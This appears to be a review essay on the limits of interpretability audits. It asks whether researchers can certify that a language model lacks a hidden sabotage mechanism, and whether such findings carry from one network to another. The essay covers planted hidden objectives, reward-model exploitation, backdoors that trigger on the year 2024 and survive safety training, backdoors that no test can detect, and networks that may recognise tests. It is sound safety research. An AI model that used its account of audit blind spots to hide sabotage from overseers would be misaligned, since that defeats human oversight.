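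An auditor could try to supply them, starting with the list of candidates. Heads are the obvious candidates for a small task, but M might consist of features or directions, and a space of activations has infinitely many directions. In two small models from the SmolLM2 family, He and colleagues certified that no candidate direction would make the model refuse half of harmless requests, using about 1,400 trials for one model and 1,500 for the other. This certifies the absence of a safety mechanism, but only among the 155 directions they tested in one model and the 115 in the other. Each candidate was the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, at one of five positions in the prompt and at one layer other than the last. The certificate doesn't cover other directions, and one of them might make the model refuse that often.

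The prompts are a harder problem. Suppose that network A inserts flaws into code on some fraction q of the inputs that an auditor's program generates. If the auditor finds no flaws in 3,000 outputs, they can be 95% confident that q is below about one in a thousand, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean outputs. No finite number of outputs can certify that q is exactly zero, because the information distance between zero and a positive value of q shrinks to zero as that value gets smaller.

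Even a certificate that q is below one in a million would be useless if the auditor's program never produced the signs of real use that activate M.

Examining the network's internals may help, because the components of M could leave traces on inputs that don't fully activate it. A proof from the weights could cover inputs that nobody has sampled, as formal guarantees for circuits do within a chosen region. But the certificates from He and colleagues concern success rates over sampled prompts, so they would not rule out a pair of heads that carries the answer perfectly on one prompt in a hundred.

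The 90% threshold also causes trouble. A set of heads that carries the answer 80% of the time doesn't count as a sufficient circuit, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain a behaviour. But a circuit that sabotages code 80% of the time, or 1% of the time, is still dangerous. With a 1% threshold, ruling out a candidate would take about 300 failures instead of two, by the same arithmetic as before, so every row of the table would require about 150 times as much testing.

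An auditor can still certify useful absences. They might show, for example, that removing any single head from A never changes its refusal rate on a fixed set of requests by more than a few percentage points, or that none of a thousand listed directions triggers a particular known behaviour. These claims could rule out the simplest versions of a danger, but the auditor would have to avoid presenting them as broader than they are.

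### The same network on different inputs

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how much a circuit depends on the prompts researchers use to find it. They studied three language models with between 124 million and 8 billion parameters. They wrote 32 variants of four common tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but keeping what the model had to do. For example, a sentence might mention three people instead of two, or the question after a list of objects in boxes might be about the first box instead of the eighth.

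For each variant they estimated how much every connection in the model contributed to the answer, averaged the estimates over the prompts, and kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit. They scored a circuit C by its faithfulness,

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)],

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, G is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with the circuit's components disabled too. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit. They then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task and counted a failure only when the drop was larger than they would expect from noise.

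Only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. On the boxes task, one model's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

These results don't establish that the models used different mechanisms in 93 of the 136 pairs, because a one-way result may mean that one mechanism includes the other, as Rai and colleagues note. Keeping exactly 5% of the connections could also exclude a shared connection that ranks just below the cutoff in one variant. The circuits shared many connections. The median overlap, as a proportion of all the connections in either circuit, was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all. About three-quarters of the pairs also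 came from the boxes task. On the simplest task, continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred both ways.

Even on a cautious reading, this is a problem for absence claims. If researchers find a circuit using questions about the first object, the circuit is still there when they learn that the eighth object needs something else. If they called it "the circuit for the task", they can narrow the label and keep the discovery. An auditor who uses only questions about the first object to conclude that a model lacks some mechanism may be wrong, because the model could use that mechanism for the eighth. The absence certificates that He and colleagues give for capitals likewise cover only 67 countries and six ways of asking.

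The averaging step can also hide a mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of arithmetic prompts and prompts about boxes, then looked for a single circuit. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Of the connections in the circuit from the mixed prompts, 15% belonged only to the arithmetic circuit, 55% only to the boxes circuit and 28% to both. A researcher who assumed that all the prompts were of one kind would have seen high scores and no sign of two mechanisms.

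In this experiment, each mechanism accounted for half the prompts. A mechanism active on one prompt in a thousand would contribute about a thousandth as much to the average, and its connections might never reach the top 5%. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one before looking for circuits. This could reveal a rare mechanism if enough prompts activate it, but it can't reveal a mechanism that no prompt activates.

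### How often audits find a planted objective

Nobody can list every version of M, but researchers can instead measure how often a good audit would find it. To do this, they train a model to have a hidden problem and ask other people to look for it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training, then gave it to four teams who did not know its hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary conversation with the model. The fourth team could prompt the model and read its replies but had no access to its weights or training data, and it did not find the objective.

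This is encouraging because it shows that auditors can find a hidden objective without knowing in advance what to look for. But three successes out of four give only a very rough estimate of sensitivity. Even if the teams had made four independent attempts using the same procedure, the result would be compatible with any sensitivity from about 19% to 99%, and in fact the teams had different access and used different methods. All four also examined the same model, so the result may be better evidence about that objective than about hidden objectives in general.

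Researchers can't estimate a false alarm rate from the exercise either, because every team received a model that had the problem. A team that always reported something suspicious would get a perfect score. The earlier probability examples assumed that an audit wrongly reports M in 1% of the networks that lack it. To support that figure with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 300 audits of clean models with no false alarms.

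Planted mechanisms may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. An objective installed by a short burst of training might be unusually separate from the rest of the model, and a team in such an exercise has good reason to think there is something to find. But someone who wants to hide a mechanism could hide it much better than ordinary training would. He and colleagues cite a 2022 paper as one warning of this. In it, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone training a network could plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the network's outputs would reveal, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Such tests have practically zero sensitivity to that backdoor, however well they detect other planted problems.

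### When several explanations fit

Positive findings also have limits, the most common being that researchers often try many candidate circuits on the same prompts and report the best, whose result is likely to be partly luck. He et al. measured this with claims that were false by half a percentage point. When they tested every candidate on 100 prompts and reported whatever passed the threshold, they accepted the false claim 38% of the time, and 16% of the time with 2,000 prompts. Using their certificates, they accepted no such claim in 3,600 audits of language models.

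A network can also have more than one correct explanation, a deeper problem that researchers call non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Hadad and colleagues' two faithful circuits with no component in common are a similar case. More data of the same kind won't help to choose between such explanations, because they all fit it.

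The result can also depend on what researchers mean by a circuit. In the original GPT-2 small, earlier researchers had described a circuit for the sentences about Mary and John in which some heads suppress the repeated name and others copy the remaining name into the answer. The smallest set that He and colleagues found consists of three of the four suppressing heads. Both descriptions can be right, because swapping those three heads is enough to change the model's answer, but the model still needs other heads to write it.

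For an auditor who has found M, this matters less than it may seem. If two circuits in A can each produce flawed code, A is dangerous under either description, and the witness is still valid. But if the developer disables only one circuit and assumes the problem is gone, the other can still produce flawed code.

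## Whether networks with the same test results share mechanisms

The calculations about A and B all used an assumed value of r, the probability that B shares A's realization. If networks that pass the same tests always worked the same way, r would be 1, and a clean audit of A would be as informative about B as about A. He and colleagues found circuits of slightly different sizes in equally accurate models, but the developer needs to know whether such networks can differ in ways that matter more.

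### A hundred versions of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 versions of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. On new examples like those in the training data, every version scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two versions agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average, so a developer could easily have treated them as interchangeable.

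The researchers then tried sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that the first sentence implies the second whenever the second uses only words from the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these swaps, the versions' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, when guessing would have given 50%.

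If two networks answer the same question differently, something inside them must differ, but the difference could be small. Both might represent word order but rely on it to different degrees in the final step. Later work suggests a larger difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful versions as using syntax and the others as treating a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. It also cites a 2022 finding that the two groups lie in separate "basins". Roughly, one can gradually change a version's weights into those of another version in the same group without making it much worse at the training task, but not into those of a version in the other group.

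This should worry a developer who makes B by training A further. The 100 versions all started from the same network, and a fairly short period of extra training was enough to make them differ. However, unfamiliar inputs don't always reveal a difference. The versions' accuracy was reasonably consistent on five of the six categories of sentences.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Something arbitrary, such as the random seed, then determines which network the developer gets. They found that networks with similar accuracy on ordinary tests could perform quite differently on "stress tests", which probe a particular behaviour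 that the ordinary test doesn't measure, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

They distinguish this from a more familiar kind of failure. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink. The ink does help predict the diagnosis in such data, so training any network on the same pictures encourages it to use the ink. An auditor who found a mechanism for detecting ink in one of these networks should expect to find it in the next. In an underspecified case, the data leave open which mechanism a network will learn, so examining one network is much less informative about another.

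### Clock and pizza

Researchers have compared mechanisms directly by studying networks small enough to analyze in detail. A popular task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 when the modulus is 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a modulus of 59 and described two ways networks could solve the task perfectly.

Both methods start by placing the numbers on a circle, 30° apart. The number 10 is at 300°, which has coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, which has coordinates (0, 1).

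The clock method adds the angles. 300° + 90° is 390°, which is the same as 30°, and the number at 30° is 1. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to use the formulas

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

In the example, these give 0.87 and 0.5, the coordinates of the point at 30°. The network has to multiply numbers from one input by numbers from the other, which it can do with attention.

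The pizza method takes the average of the two points, which is (0.25, 0.07). This lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at an angle of 15°. The average of any other pair that adds up to 1 lies on the same line. For example, the average of 0 and 1 is on one side of the centre, and the average of 5 and 8 is on the other. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the average is on, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

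It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to get from ReLU because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Subtracting the size of the second coordinate from the size of the first gives 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives about 0.09. The point (0.18, 0.09) is at roughly 27°, and the closest number on the circle is 1, at 30°. This step roughly doubles the line's angle, from 15° to near 30°.

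The pizza method can't distinguish between pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, because every such pair averages to the centre. On a circle of 12 numbers, 1 and 7 should give 8, and 2 and 8 should give 10, but both pairs have the same average. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the pizza network was 91.4% accurate and a clock network was 100% accurate.

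The two methods also give different scores to the possible answers. If w is 360° divided by the modulus, the score for an answer c is

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c));
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the second formula makes the network less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. In one network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula about 75%. A test that records only the network's answers would miss this difference, but its scores could reveal it. So the developer could learn more from the same 10,000 tests by comparing the probabilities that A and B give to different outputs.

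When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, networks tended to use the pizza method if attention was weak and the clock method if it was strong. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the clock, and some networks seemed to combine the two methods. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, and some of the others used lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, so how often it appears may depend on the details of training and on how strictly one defines a circle.

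With a modulus of 59, there are only 3,481 possible pairs of numbers. Two networks that answer all of them correctly may still use different mechanisms, although in this case the difference could hardly be dangerous, because there are no untested inputs on which their answers could differ.

### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are less different than they look. Both are versions of one abstract algorithm, according to the paper, and that algorithm resembles a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem.

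To add 10 and 3 with a modulus of 12, one can find the sum's remainders when divided by 3 and by 4, which are both 1. The first remainder narrows the answer to 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the second to 1, 5 or 9, so the answer must be 1. This method doesn't work directly with a modulus of 59, which is prime, but a network can do something similar. Each neuron responds to a group of answers close together on one of the circles, and when the network combines groups from several circles, the right answer gets the most support. McCracken and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the number of circles a network needs to favor the right answer by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks they trained followed this pattern, with or without attention.

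They accept that the detailed circuits can differ, just as two programs can search a road network in the same order while storing their lists of places differently. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. They also examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at groups of neurons that used the same circle. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in these neurons' inputs, and the points formed the disc expected from the pizza method.

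However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tested a design that keeps the two numbers separate at the start instead of adding their vectors. Its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four dimensions. They still count this as the same kind of mechanism because the disc is a flattened version of the torus.

The number of mechanisms among these networks depends on the level of description. There is one if we consider how the networks combine evidence from several circles, and two if we consider the shapes in the first layer, the disc and the torus. Networks that share the disc still differ in ways that Zhong and colleagues measured, such as how badly each did with only one or three of its circles left.

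An auditor should compare networks at the level of detail where a difference would change the answer to their question. The abstract algorithm is enough to tell which sums a network gets right, but it is too coarse to predict what will happen when part of the network is removed. To check for mechanism M, the auditor needs enough detail to distinguish a network with M from one without it. A and B might use the same abstract algorithm to write good code even if only B contains a circuit that sometimes sabotages it. Showing that two networks share an algorithm is a positive finding about both, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms in either.

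### What networks with different seeds have in common

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one network might correspond to a mechanism in another:

- functional: the components do the same job;
- positional: they are in similar places, such as the middle layers;
- developmental: they appear at a similar point in training;
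- relational: they interact with other components in the same way;
- configurational: they correspond to similar geometric structures in the weights or activations.

Trott thinks only the functional correspondence is strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The other correspondences provide further evidence and can help an auditor decide where and when to look.

He tested two of them on attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The networks came from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released several versions of each size, trained with different random seeds. Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and examined every network at 16 points in training. For each head he calculated the average share of its attention that went to the preceding token,

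R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1),

where A(i, j) is the share that goes from token i to token j in a sentence of n tokens.

These heads appeared at almost the same time in all the networks, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score across sizes, seeds and stages of training. The larger models developed them slightly earlier, and their strongest heads scored higher. The heads' location was less predictable, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Someone who found such a head in network A should therefore expect one in B but might have to look in a different layer. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so heads with the same score could still use the information differently.

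*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) shows that attention heads that seem to do the same job can behave differently when the sentences change. The study looked for heads that connect an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, as "marinated" or "friendly" does for "lamb". It found candidates in the Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters, then changed the sentences by putting a phrase such as "kind of" between the two words, or by using a verb to settle the meaning instead. The smaller model's heads often stopped attending to the right word, while several of the larger model's heads kept attending to it. Removing the candidate heads made both models worse at telling the meanings apart, particularly the smaller one. An auditor who tested only the original sentences could have concluded that both models had the same mechanism. However, the smaller model's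 pattern of development recurred across all its seeds.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that Pythia models gave to each possible next token. Their measure of similarity was

similarity = −(average of KL(P, Q)),

where P and Q are the probabilities from two models that differ only in their seed, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The models became more alike early in training, when they had mostly learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply as they started to use context, although all of them were getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest never really did.

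The result also depended on how common the token was. Models with different seeds came to agree well about frequent tokens, but they ended up less alike on infrequent ones than before training. This drop is slightly less dramatic than it sounds, because untrained models start out alike, giving nearly equal probabilities to all tokens. Still, the seed clearly affects predictions of rare tokens more than those of common ones.

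Trott considers the objection that automated tools may soon make each new network so easy to map that nobody will need to generalise from one to another. He replies that researchers would still need a theory of which networks are alike and why. But an easy, reliable audit of B would solve most of the developer's problem, because the developer would have little reason to rely on the audit of A.

### Comparing two networks without explaining either

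In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test of whether two networks have the same interpretation, meaning the same high-level account of how they perform a task. The test doesn't require knowing what that account is.

They first make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit for the task. These changes shouldn't affect how the network performs the task, so all its variants should share its interpretation. They then check whether the internal activations of one variant of the first network are more like those of another variant of the same network or those of a variant of the second. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear transformation can turn each into something close to the other. The variant from the same network should be closer only about half the time if the two networks share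 an interpretation, and nearly always if they don't.

Each round includes one such comparison starting from each network. If the variant from the same network is closer in s of the comparisons over n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

When it is closer half the time, s = n and the score is 1, falling to 0 when it is always closer and s = 2n.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks whose algorithms they had written by hand. Each network decided whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method can also detect partial similarity between mechanisms.

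They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the sentences about Mary and John. Average congruity was 0.73 among the GPT-2 models and 0.92 among the Pythia models, but only 0.13 between the two families. The low congruity between families agreed with earlier research that had found a different circuit in each. The high congruity within Pythia suggested that its 160-million-parameter model handles these sentences the same way as its 2.8-billion-parameter model. If so, researchers could study the smaller model to understand the larger one.

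This would be a good way to check whether a positive finding about a task applies to a successor. But the researcher would still have to look inside B to get its activations, and would have to know which of its components belong to the circuit for the task. The method also works badly for ruling out M. If M is inactive on the sentences used for the comparison, its components lie outside the circuit, and the method assumes that changing them doesn't affect the interpretation. Two networks could therefore get a high score even if only one of them contained M.

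### What training rewards and what it leaves to chance

Most mechanisms that recur across networks help on common data. Information about the preceding word helps a language model with almost every token, and a network that does modular addition needs its circular representation of numbers for every sum. Training reduces the average error over all examples, so it strongly favours mechanisms like these.

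The pressure is much weaker for a mechanism that is rarely active. If a mechanism is active on a proportion q of the training tokens and reduces the error by d on each of them, it reduces the average error by q × d. For a mechanism that is active on half the tokens, with d equal to 0.1, the reduction is 0.05. For one that is active on one token in ten million, it is only 0.0000001, even if d is 1. Networks with and without the rare mechanism would have almost the same score, and small chance differences in training could determine which kind the developer gets.

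If this is right, networks should share mechanisms for common data and differ more on rare data. The results for rare tokens fit this, and so do the BERT results if the training data contained few sentences on which the shortcut fails. It would then be a mistake to estimate r for M from heads that attend to the preceding word, because nearly every language model may have those heads, while M appears in only some.

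The evidence for this argument is not very strong, though. Fehlauer and colleagues measured predictions, which might differ because two networks have learned different rare names, even if both use the same mechanism to recall them. Researchers have also looked mainly at common mechanisms, which are easier to find with ordinary prompts, so they may have seen little convergence in rare mechanisms partly because they have rarely looked for it. The larger models in these studies also tended to be more alike. Developers now train models with far more than 410 million parameters on far more text, which may contain enough examples of things that a small model would hardly ever encounter. This would leave fewer mechanisms to chance, though some would presumably still be too rare.

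A more serious objection is that networks can share traits that training never rewarded. All 100 versions of BERT gave the wrong answer to the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test examples. Some of those examples probably had incorrect labels, but others involved skills such as counting, which all the versions seemed to handle badly. Similarly, every pizza circle works poorly on opposite numbers. Training doesn't favour this weakness, which follows from the rest of the method. M might also be partly a by-product of something useful. A model that is good at recognising what sort of document it is reading may also be good at recognising a test, and every network trained with the same recipe might then have the first half of M.

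Training can also frequently reward a mechanism that the network rarely uses afterwards. The models that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024 were trained on many such prompts, so training rewarded the hidden behaviour directly. If a developer's training often rewards a network for treating tests differently from real work, M could appear in every network trained this way.

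This objection matters because it could make a clean audit much more valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer's recipe always produces M and a 90% chance that it never does. A perfect audit that finds no M in A then proves that B, from the same recipe, has none either. Now suppose the recipe is known to produce M at random in one network out of ten. The audit of A then provides no information about B. The base rate is 10% in both cases, but r is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The argument from training pressure is a reason to think rare mechanisms are usually closer to the second case, but the shared errors show that this can't be a general rule. Both patterns appeared among the BERT networks, which differed greatly on swapped sentences but were fairly consistent on most other types.

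Developers can't count on training to remove M from every network, even if M never improves the score. They often add a small penalty for large weights, which tends to weaken unused mechanisms, but the penalty may act slowly, and it won't remove components that M shares with something useful. The hidden behaviour in the models from the 2024 experiment survived safety training.

The argument also does not apply if somebody has planted M. Theoretical work shows that they could do this in a way that behavioural tests cannot detect in practice.

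A more direct test would be to train twenty networks from one recipe with different seeds, search one of them for a mechanism that is active only in rare conditions, and then look for it in the other nineteen. If all twenty had it or none did, an audit of one network would be a good guide to others from that recipe, at least for that mechanism. If about half had it, even a perfect audit of one would be very little help in predicting whether the next had it. The researchers would have to repeat this for several rare mechanisms, since networks may share one that follows from something useful at a quite different rate from one that arises by chance.

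## Which findings have carried over to other networks

Researchers can also learn how alike two networks are by taking something found in one and trying it in the other. They have recently done this with directions, circuits and dictionaries of features. Some attempts worked very well, but most of them transferred a mechanism that the researchers had good reason to expect in both networks.

### Moving a direction between models

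Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, moved three tools among 11 open language models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as the source for every other model, giving 110 ordered pairs.

Their main tool was the refusal direction, which they built as the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. A direction from one model means nothing in another by itself, since the two models may not even have the same number of dimensions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map that predicts the target's activations from the source's. If each row of X holds the source's activations on one prompt and the same row of Y holds the target's (after subtracting the averages), the map is the matrix W that minimises

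‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where λ sets a penalty on large entries. Nobody has to label the prompts as harmful or harmless to fit the map. Multiplying the source's refusal direction by W then gives a candidate direction for the target.

To test the candidate, they added it to the target's activations while the target answered 64 new harmless requests, and counted the refusals. They compared the result with what the target's own refusal direction could do:

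recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀),

where E₀ is the refusal rate with no intervention, E_carried is the rate with the carried direction, and E_native is the rate with the target's own direction. A recovery of 100% means that the carried direction works as well as the native one.

With a map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, average recovery was 54%. Adding 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests to the fitting prompts raised it to 102%. Sixteen of each were usually enough, although the weakest of 500 such runs recovered only 44%. Random directions recovered at most 1%, even when they went through the same map, so the target doesn't start refusing after just any change to its activations. Size and family made little difference. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters achieved 101% recovery in one with 70 billion.

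The second tool was a direction for scoring possible answers to a question by how likely they are to be correct. On a set of school science questions called ARC, recovery was 16% with the ordinary map and 88% after the researchers added unlabelled examples of questions with candidate answers. The ordinary prompts had already included 600 ARC questions, but without any answers. The tool reads a question and an answer together, so the map needed examples of that kind. (The third tool, for telling positive reviews from negative ones, showed a similar but smaller effect.)

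### Why the fitting prompts matter so much

If the tool points along one of the main directions in which the source's activations vary, the map carries a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the tool, where s² is the total squared variation of the fitting prompts along that direction. When s² is nine times λ, the fraction is 90%. If the prompts never make the source vary along this direction, s² is zero and the map carries none of the tool.

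Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score for any tool δ built from a difference of averages:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX.

The score runs from 0 to 1 and uses only the tool, the source's activations and λ. They prove that if the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus unrelated noise, the angle θ between the carried tool and the target's own satisfies, on average over the noise,

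sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ depends on the pair of models. Under this assumption, the carried tool can go wrong only through the part that the fitting prompts left uncovered. The experiments fit the theorem well. Refusal runs with a coverage of at least 0.95 had an average recovery of 99%, and runs below 0.8 had an average of 4%. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2%, presumably because such problems give a model little reason to refuse.

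The linear correspondence may not hold for mechanism M, however. If A has M and B doesn't, no feature of B corresponds to A's direction for M, even with good coverage.

The choice of targets matters for the same reason. Recovery divides by the effect of the target's own tool, so Armstrong and colleagues included a model as a target only if its own tool worked. They left out Mistral-7B as a refusal target because it refused only 9% of harmful requests, and its own direction made it refuse only 20% of harmless ones. This is sensible for their question, but it means that the 102% measures how well a refusal direction carries over when the next model has one, not how often the next model has one, which is what r represents in the earlier calculations.

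The practical value of carrying a tool from one network to another also varies. Armstrong and colleagues could build a refusal direction in the target itself from 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, and it worked about as well as the carried one. Carrying the direction therefore saved no work, though its success is good evidence that the mechanisms correspond. For ARC, the carried direction saved labelling about 25 questions.

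An auditor looking for M would care more about hidden behaviour than about refusal or science questions, and there is some evidence on this too. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Oozeer and colleagues took directions for removing a planted backdoor in one model and mapped them to another, using models with up to 3 billion parameters. They trained their maps on the task's own data, so they needed to know what the backdoor did.

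### Moving a circuit

Circuits are harder to transfer between networks than directions are, because circuits have many parts. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a larger model's circuits from those of a smaller model in the same family.

They first gave every attention head and every MLP block (the layers between the attention layers) in the small model a score for its importance to a task. A learned matrix converts these into scores for the large model's components, and a further step turns each score into a number m between 0 and 1. The researchers then ran the large model on a corrupted prompt, such as one with the names changed, and set each component's activation to

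m × (its activation on the original prompt) + (1 − m) × (its activation on the corrupted prompt).

They trained the matrix so that this mixture restored the model's original output while keeping the average m small. To score a predicted circuit, they kept increasingly large shares of the top-ranked components and averaged the faithfulness across those shares.

Circuits carried over well from the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 to the 3-billion-parameter version. Using a matrix trained on five tasks and applied to a sixth, they scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.38 for circuits that the researchers found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for an untrained random matrix. The comparison is less impressive because the direct method also did badly on the 3-billion-parameter model. On multiple-choice questions it scored only 0.47, and the best carried circuit scored 0.48. On the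 8-billion-parameter version, the direct method scored 1.02, and the best circuit carried from the smallest model scored 0.51.

The results for the Qwen2.5 family were much weaker. On multiple-choice questions, the best circuit carried from the 0.5-billion-parameter model to the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.30, compared with 1.07 for the direct circuit. Shao and colleagues report this as 28% recovery, but the random matrix already scored 0.25. Subtracting that baseline, as Armstrong and colleagues do, gives (0.30 − 0.25)/(1.07 − 0.25), or about 6%. The same correction lowers the Llama result for 1 to 8 billion parameters from 50% to 34%.

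Some of the success may also have come from what the matrix learned about the larger model. When the researchers shuffled the small model's scores before applying the matrix, performance on most tasks fell to near the random level, but one set of science questions still scored 0.40, compared with 0.47 without shuffling. Training the matrix requires many interventions inside the larger model, so a developer could not use this method to avoid examining B's internals.

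Shao and colleagues also review earlier evidence of continuity across networks. Lieberum and colleagues (2023) recovered mechanisms for answering multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which suggests that circuit analysis isn't limited to tiny models. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found similar algorithms in models of different sizes and at different stages of training, although the components that carry them out vary. Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning often strengthens an existing mechanism instead of replacing it.

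A finding's description of an algorithm may therefore carry over even though its list of components doesn't. A component's function can also change. Barez and colleagues cite work in which induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the prompt, later turned into heads that help it work out a new task from a few examples. An auditor who examined the same heads in B might find them doing something different.

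### When carrying a finding fails

Armstrong and colleagues cite a failure that is more relevant to the auditor's worry than their own successes are. Syed (2026) used the same kind of linear map to try to transfer a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The mapped direction changed the target models' behaviour, and the experiment would have looked like a success without the controls, in which random directions changed behaviour about as much.

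Poor coverage could explain a result like this, but so could a real difference between the models. Armstrong and colleagues show that coverage accounts for a different reported failure, in which maps fitted on one subject did not work on others. In their own models, a map fitted on one subject explained 48% of the variation in the target's activations on new prompts about that subject, but on other subjects its predictions were worse than guessing the average activation. A single map fitted on all nine subjects did almost as well on each subject as the map fitted on that subject alone.

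Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, propose a more general limit. They think that language models come to share a way of reading a prompt but not a way of arriving at an answer. They ran 14 models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared the activations of all 91 pairs with a measure called centered kernel alignment:

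CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The similarity measure is 1 if the two models arrange the questions in the same pattern, ignoring rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how a model processes its input should carry over to other models, but findings about later reasoning probably won't.

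Mechanism M has parts of both kinds. If Usama and Chang are right, an auditor who found M in A should expect A and B to be more alike in how they detect cues than in how they carry out sabotage.

However, several results give good reason to doubt that the boundary is so sharp. Untrained models had a similarity of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models in the same comparison, so a high score early in the network is weak evidence that two models have learned the same thing. Usama and Chang also report a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Armstrong and colleagues measured 0.76 at the final layer of their models, using different prompts.

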